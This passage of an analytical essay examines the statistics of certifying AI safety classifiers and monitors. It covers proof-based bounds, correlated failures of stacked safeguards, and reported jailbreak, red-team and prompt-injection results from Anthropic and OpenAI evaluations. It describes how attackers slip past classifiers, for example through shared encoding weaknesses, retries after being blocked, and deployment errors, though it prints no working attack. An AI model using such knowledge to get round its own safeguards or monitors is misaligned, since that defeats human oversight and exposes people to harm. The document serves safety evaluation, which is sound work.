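For a target failure rate of one in a billion, testing alone requires three billion cases. Proving the classifier correct on all but a thousandth of inputs reduces that to three million, and proving it correct on all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000. If the unproven share is no more than one in a billion, no sampling is necessary.

These figures are calculations, but Ray and Thakkar also ran experiments at less extreme rates. For a program that classified server load, DiSE could tell whether the rate was above or below a threshold after about 520 runs, however close the rate was to the threshold. Plain sampling could not decide within 200,000 runs when the difference was 0.05 percentage points or less. DiSE was also tested on 126 programs from a software verification competition. Its interval was at least as narrow as the one from proof alone for 121 of them. It did better than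 sampling alone on 64 and worse on 62, so its advantage over sampling depends on the program.

DiSE handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs whose probabilities are known exactly, a setting very different from a neural network reading text. A developer could more plausibly prove something about a simple rule placed in front of the classifier, such as one that blocks every message containing a listed phrase. If the rule caught 99.9 percent of harmful requests, the classifier would need to handle three million cases from the other 0.1 percent without a failure. DiSE can draw inputs directly from an unproven region because it has a formula for their distribution. Without such a formula, the developer would have to collect about three billion harmful requests to find three million that the rule didn't catch. The rule would save most of the work of labelling and checking the requests,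 but the developer would still have to collect all of them.

Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For a classifier, that description includes the share *w*, which attackers can change by avoiding the listed phrases.

### A lower bound for one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) examine the system's internals differently in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A language model chooses each word fragment at random from probabilities that it calculates, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. They bound the probability of a harmful answer to one given prompt, not the miss rate over a population of requests.

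One method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching any branch is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Once the text on a branch is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the method can add the branch's whole probability to a running total without exploring it further. To find harmful branches quickly, it favours those where the model's internal activity resembles that seen with harmful answers. A poor search gives a lower total, but the total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful answer.

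In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of one ran from zero to about 4 or 5 percent. A tree search with the same budget gave a proven lower bound of 6 in 10 million at one randomness setting. At the least random setting, the lower bound was below one in a billion billion.

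A lower bound of 6 in 10 million disproves a claim that the model answers this prompt harmfully less than once in a billion attempts, but a lower bound can't support such a claim, because the unexplored branches may contain much more harm than the search found. The paper's upper bounds come from ordinary sampling, so certifying a rate of one in a billion for even a single prompt would take about three billion harmless answers. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the method to whole populations of prompts for future work. They criticise earlier studies that sample from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, because those studies estimate rare harm without a guarantee.

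### Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards

Developers often use more than one safeguard, and it is tempting to multiply their miss rates. If two classifiers each miss 1 percent of harmful requests and either can block a request alone, multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 percent. This is correct only if they fail independently. The individual rates alone allow anything from zero, if they never miss the same request, to 1 percent, if they always do. (In the two-stage design described earlier, where both classifiers must flag a request to block it, the combined miss rate would be between 1 and 2 percent.)

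For two safeguards with miss rates *p* and correlation ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

When *p* is small, *p*² is tiny and the second term soon dominates, as the table shows for two safeguards at 1 percent.

| Correlation between misses | Joint miss rate | Chance of no joint miss in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 34% |
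| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |

If two classifiers each miss 1% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, the rate at which both miss the same case is about 11 times the product of their individual miss rates. Even at that higher rate, a test of 1,000 cases has about a one-in-three chance of containing no joint misses.

Safety engineers have had separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, hoping that the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a test by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. If one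 version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

Harmful requests also vary in difficulty. Suppose 1 percent of them use an encoding that each of two classifiers misses half the time. Each classifier misses about 0.5 percent of all other requests, and within each group the two fail independently. Each then misses about 1 percent of requests overall, but both miss the same request about 0.25 percent of the time, which is 25 times the 0.01 percent given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Two classifiers trained on similar data could easily share such a weakness, and an attacker who can test against both will look for one.

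If a developer could assume that the two classifiers fail independently, 150 harmful requests that both classifiers caught would be enough to certify a joint miss rate of 0.01 percent at 95 percent confidence. Testing the combination directly takes 29,956 requests, and at least one classifier must catch each of them. Two independent classifiers that each miss exactly 1 percent of harmful requests would pass the direct test only 5 percent of the time, because their joint miss rate is exactly at the target.

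Showing that failures are independent is no easier. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Someone who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate for the whole system about 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that testers have to measure the joint failures themselves, which again requires a direct test.

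A developer can run that test with less computation by running the second classifier only on requests that the first has missed. If the first misses 1 percent, the developer must show that the second misses at most 1 percent of those, which requires the second to catch all of 299 requests that the first missed. But collecting those 299 requests still takes about 29,900 harmful requests, almost the same number as before.

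## What published safety evaluations report

### 10,000 synthetic attacks

A test of 10,000 harmful cases can certify a miss rate of 0.03 percent if the classifier misses none of them. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a test of that size on a version of Claude guarded by its first Constitutional Classifiers. About 440 of the synthetic attacks, or 4.4 percent, succeeded.

The error bars on Anthropic's chart come from the normal approximation, which gives a 95 percent interval of 4.0 to 4.8 percent. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is the same to one decimal place, because the approximation works well with hundreds of failures. The choice of denominator also matters little. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports its main result for held-out attacks, which use techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and counts 5,681 of them. With that denominator, the exact interval is 3.9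 to 5.0 percent.

The team started from ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them in thousands of ways, using published jailbreaks and some of its own. It then discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The 4.4 percent therefore applies to attacks on those ten questions that work on an unprotected model, in the proportions the generating process happened to produce. Real attackers may use a different mix, and the interval does not account for that difference.

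The interval is also too narrow for claims about other questions, because the test used only ten. When Anthropic paid people to attack an earlier prototype, four of their reports contained answers to the hardest of ten questions and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest, so success depends on the question. If results for the same question had a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 prompts would provide as much information as about 910 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.4.

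The team also used its jailbreak dataset to set thresholds for its two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. It tried different combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. If those attacks included the ones behind the 4.4 percent, that figure is slightly too low. In a test on 5,681 attacks, the best of 100 equally good combinations with independent results would look about 0.7 percentage points better than it really was. Real combinations catch mostly the same attacks, so the bias is probably much smaller.

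### Two meanings of 95 percent

The 4.4 percent failure rate is for Claude and its classifiers together. Without classifiers, Claude blocked 14 percent of the attacks and 86 percent succeeded, so the classifiers let through roughly 4.4/86, or 5.1 percent, of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic first reported that the guarded system refused over 95 percent of attacks, and later that the classifiers blocked 95 percent of attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's own training. Both statements are accurate, but they use different denominators and agree only because Claude alone refused so few of these attacks.

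In another experiment, the team ran a random tenth of the queries from its red-teaming programme against several versions of the system. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14 percent against one with ordinary safety training, and 0.5 percent once both classifiers were added. The last figure is about a ninth of 4.4 percent, mainly because most of these queries would have failed even without the classifiers. The queries that still succeeded amount to about 3.6 percent of the number that worked on the model with ordinary safety training.

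In 5,000 ordinary conversations, Claude's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The classifiers may still have caused it. If both versions of Claude received the same conversations and the classifiers could only add refusals, they caused all of the roughly 19 extra refusals, and the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of extra refusals is 0.56 percent.

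In a later summary, Anthropic reported that a newer system refused 0.05 percent of queries, 87 percent less than the original. The 87 percent figure compares a month of live traffic with the earlier sample of 5,000. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the older design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

### Red teaming without a universal jailbreak

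Over two months, 183 active participants tried to jailbreak the prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 submitted reports contained one.

*Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the effort behind this result at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but gives no interval for the chance of failure. If each participant counts as one trial, no successes among 183 people gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.6 percent on the success rate for similar people making a similar effort. In the public demonstration of a later version, 4 of the 339 participants counted (1.2 percent) cleared every level, which is consistent with that bound.

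The prototype with this record also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it could not have been sold. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a deployment error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair for a claim about the classifiers alone, but anyone certifying the whole safeguard would have to count it. Cunningham and colleagues later listed such errors among the main lessons of their work, noting that these errors can defeat even a perfect classifier.

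### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues measured the robustness of these classifiers' successors mainly by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions. The paper's comparison of the systems gives only the rates, so the last column of this table adds exact 95 percent intervals, calculated as if every query were an independent trial.

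| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The final system's observed rate is about a quarter of the first one's, but if the two were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15 percent of the time. The corresponding probability for the second system compared with the first is about 25 percent. According to Anthropic's summary, the second system cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but the counts are compatible with anything from a 95 percent reduction to a doubling. If the true rates of the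 first and final systems matched the observed rates, the team would need about 800,000 queries against each system for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The order of the last three systems is even less certain. One more vulnerability found in the final system would have raised its rate to 0.010 per thousand queries, making it worse than the two before it. There is better evidence that the change all three share, reading each answer together with its request, lowers the rate. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and chance alone would produce a gap that large 4 to 5 percent of the time. Combining the systems after seeing the counts makes this evidence look a little stronger than it is.

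Anthropic also stresses that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system, defined here as one that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Testing of the first system found four in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a test of 198,000 queries would find none about 32 percent of the time.

### What counts as a trial

All these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each query as an independent trial. A vulnerability normally requires at least six successful answers, and a red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing it. Those queries are attempts to improve one idea, so their outcomes are strongly correlated.

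Hours of effort may be a better unit. Red teamers found one vulnerability in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If discoveries occurred at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval would run from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. At the pessimistic end, one person working full time would find a vulnerability about every eight weeks on average. The calculation also assumes that an hour from a beginner counts as much as an hour from an expert.

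The paper also reports that the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. A minimum depends heavily on the number of discoveries. If discovery times for every system followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that measures like this depend on the volume of red teaming, which is why they prefer the rate per query.

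The rate has its own complications:

- The denominator includes only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused. This removes people who used the free access for other purposes, but it also makes the denominator depend on the classifier under test. A user whose attacks nearly all got through would drop out of it.
- The campaigns differed. Before the third, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Most of these changes should have helped attackers, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest.
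- The systems protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little for the first two, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.
- The count for the third system covers only the bounty programme. Experts working outside it did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper gives the size of each campaign but no rule for ending it. With so few discoveries, the rule could greatly affect the estimated rate. A team that stopped soon after each discovery would overstate the rate, and one that continued until it had gone a long time without a discovery would understate it.

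### Tuning on the test set

Cunningham and colleagues also compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. They included only people whose exchanges had never been used for training. This is better than splitting the exchanges at random, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. The best probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed. If the exchanges were independent, the exact 95 percent interval would be about 1.1 to 1.7 percent.

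They then took a weighted average of the scores from each pair of classifiers, choosing the weight that gave the lowest attack success rate on those same exchanges. The figures for the combinations are therefore too favourable. The bias is likely to be small, because they tuned only one weight per pair and found that equal weights did almost as well for the best combination. It does not affect the count of one vulnerability in the final system, because red-teamers attacked that system with new queries.

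OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, discloses a more serious form of reuse. OpenAI measured the model's resistance to prompt injection on portions of the data used in training, and it warns that the results do not show how the model would handle new attacks. A confidence interval cannot correct for this overlap between training and test data.

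### OpenAI's biology monitor

The published figure closest to a classifier's miss rate is in the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes a monitor that reads conversations about biological and chemical risks and can block the model's answers. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours looking for unsafe conversations and flagged 309. When OpenAI simulated the blocking on those conversations, the monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7 percent.

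The card gives both the denominator and the number of misses, so a reader can calculate the bound. The observed miss rate is 1.3 percent, and the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 2.9 percent. If the 309 conversations were independent draws from the target population, the result could certify a failure rate below 3 percent. It could not certify a rate below 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

The conversations came from people trying to get unsafe answers, which makes them more relevant than invented prompts. But some probably came from the same person using the same approach, which would make the effective sample size smaller than 309. The test also replayed existing conversations, whereas an attacker blocked by the real monitor could rewrite the request and try again. OpenAI states that the simulation leaves this out. The account of the monitor includes no false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell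 how much harmless biology content it would block.

In the same card, a perfect score in one small category is weak evidence of a low failure rate. For avoiding unsafe answers in the extremist propaganda category, o3 scores 1 and o4-mini scores 0.93. According to a footnote, the category has only 30 prompts, and o4-mini refused 28 of them. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent for a model that handles all 30 safely and 19.5 percent for one that handles 28 safely. If the two models were equally safe, both failures would fall on o4-mini about a quarter of the time.

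In the part of the card about dangerous capabilities, OpenAI uses the bootstrap for its intervals and warns that they can be too narrow for small datasets, especially when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent and there are few attempts. This warning applies well to these safety scores, which are nearly always near 0 or 100 percent. OpenAI's bootstrap also resamples a model's attempts at each problem while keeping the problems fixed, so it ignores most of the uncertainty from the choice of problems. This is the distinction NIST draws between performance on a benchmark and performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

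### A rate with four decimal places

The GPT-5.4 card gives a much more precise-looking estimate, that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. This leaves a violation rate of 0.0466 percent, or about one output in 2,100. For the estimate, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. The estimate covers the model alone, without the product's other safeguards.

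A plain random sample would need 5,990 outputs with no violations to show with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.05 percent. A model with a true rate of 0.0466 percent would produce such a sample about 6 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of certifying that model at 0.05 percent, a developer would need about 2.6 million outputs. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001 percentage points, the last decimal place of the 0.0466 percent figure, would take about 470 million. Weighted sampling can need fewer outputs, but automatic labelling adds errors. A labeller that wrongly marked one compliant output in 2,000 as a violation would produce a measured rate of about 0.05 percent even if there were no violations.

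This rate also differs from a miss rate in a more basic way, because its denominator includes all outputs. If one conversation in a thousand invited harassment and violations occurred only in those, a rate of 0.0466 percent would mean that the model failed in nearly half of them. The estimate therefore shows how much harmful output to expect in ordinary use, but provides very little information about how the model responds to someone seeking harmful output.

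OpenAI uses these estimates for a narrower purpose, to check before release that violations are not about to increase sharply. It says that in earlier research the method could predict whether very large increases would occur, despite changes in traffic and imperfect reconstruction of the original conversations. This use is reasonable and requires far less precision than the four decimal places reported.

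### Refusals by the model and misses by the classifier

Recent system cards report many results for a model with its external classifiers switched off. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure only the model's own refusals, and according to the card, classifiers make the deployed system much harder to attack. In a separate account of the launch, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

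Astra answered the remaining 8.5 percent of requests, but that figure is not the classifiers' miss rate or the share of attacks that would succeed in the product. To find the share that would succeed, OpenAI would have to run the classifiers on the requests Astra answered. If they missed 1 percent of those, 0.085 percent of the original requests would get through. The miss rate would have to be measured on that group because requests that fool the model may also be unusually good at fooling a classifier.

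Comparisons with older models also need care. The Astra card explains that attacker models generated its fixed set of jailbreaks with instructions to get past earlier GPT models, so those models are expected to score lower. If the cybersecurity set was made the same way, part of the gap between 59 and 91.5 percent comes from choosing attacks that the older model was vulnerable to. As a useful precaution, OpenAI had a held-out attacker, which had not produced any training data, write half of the prompts in the fixed set.

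The Astra card publishes 95 percent intervals with the refusal rates for its fixed jailbreaks. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, it reports a worst case, as the GPT-5.4 card did. The model passes the Astra test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts, which reflects a persistent attacker's experience better than an average would. For prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in outside content, the card still reports averages. Resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which cuts the failure rate from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. If each attack independently had a 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 19 percent of the time.

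An outside test of a later model shows why evaluators should measure the layers separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of one model with different safeguards. One benchmark tested whether the model would help someone evade screening meant to prevent biological misuse. Every version with the full production safeguards always refused, but an early version without the external classifiers rarely did, so the classifiers provided nearly all the protection on this task. A test of only the complete product would have found no failures and would not have revealed this dependence on the classifiers.

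After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio found, but weaker evidence about other biological requests, because OpenAI made the change knowing which task the model had failed.

### The same items side by side

The table compares five of these results. The layer is the part of the system that the test could have caught failing.

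| Result | Layer tested | Denominator | Failures | Source of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, synthetic attacks | Model and classifiers | 10,000 prompts, or 5,681 held out | 4.4% | Disguised versions of ten questions |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | Model and classifiers | 198,000 queries | 1 vulnerability | Paid red-teamers with eight questions |
| OpenAI, biology monitor | Monitor | 309 unsafe conversations | 4 | Conversations flagged by red-teamers |
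| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 harassment estimate | Model | All outputs | 0.0466%, estimated | Traffic to an earlier model |
| OpenAI, Astra cybersecurity jailbreaks | Model | Jailbreak requests | 8.5% | OpenAI's evaluation set |

Only the monitor result is a miss rate for a classifier alone, and it comes from the smallest sample with a stated size. Ranking the five results by failure rate would put the final Anthropic system first and the Astra model last, but that order mostly reflects their different denominators. An attack that succeeds after 3,000 queries counts as one failure in 3,000 in the second row, but it would count as one failure in one if the test scored each attacker's overall result.

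None of the five is a certificate in the sense used here, because none tests a stated target rate under a passing rule fixed in advance. The GPT-5.4 card comes close when it compares two models on cybersecurity requests. The share of safe answers on synthetic prompts fell from 99.3 to 98.7 percent, which OpenAI describes as "still within an acceptable range". A certificate would have required stating that range as a number before the test. Detecting a difference of this size with 80 percent power would take about 3,400 prompts for each model, if each had its own sample.

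### Why developers rely on red teams and monitoring

Developers give several reasons for not using a miss rate as their main evidence. Anthropic's is that some failures matter more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions involved in making a weapon, so an occasional miss provides little help. A universal jailbreak provides much more, and having people search for one is a more direct test than running a random sample of harmful prompts.

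The paper illustrates this with a simple model of a project that has many steps. It assumes that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful red-teamer, and otherwise gets partial information. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6 percent. The paper acknowledges that independence is a simplification. If an attack that works at one step works at all of them, the chance stays at 60 percent. The argument therefore supports measuring how often one attack works across many questions, as the vulnerability counts do, but the result still needs an interval around it.

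Attackers also change their methods, so any fixed set of prompts becomes less relevant over time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks may overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming as well. Red-teamers may have an easier task than real attackers in one respect. Anthropic points out that its demonstration graded answers automatically, whereas someone following harmful instructions would have to find out in practice whether they worked. The grading was also imperfect, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of submissions.

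Monitoring is meant to cover what these tests leave out. OpenAI relies on human monitoring to deal with people who adapt after its biology monitor blocks them, and the GPT-5.4 card describes reviews and restrictions for accounts that trigger its cybersecurity classifiers often enough. The benefit depends on how many attempts an account gets before someone intervenes. With ten independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 12 percent of the time at the biology monitor's observed miss rate of 1.3 percent, and 26 percent of the time at the upper bound of 2.9 percent. To count monitoring toward a certificate, a developer would have to measure the number of attempts as well as the miss rate.

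OpenAI also withholds some evidence deliberately. The GPT-5.4 card summarises an internal report on its cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI says the full version contains information that attackers could use. This is a good reason to keep successful prompts and classifier details private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of test cases, the number of misses and the rule for ending the test. Publishing those would help readers judge the result and give attackers very little help in getting past the classifier.
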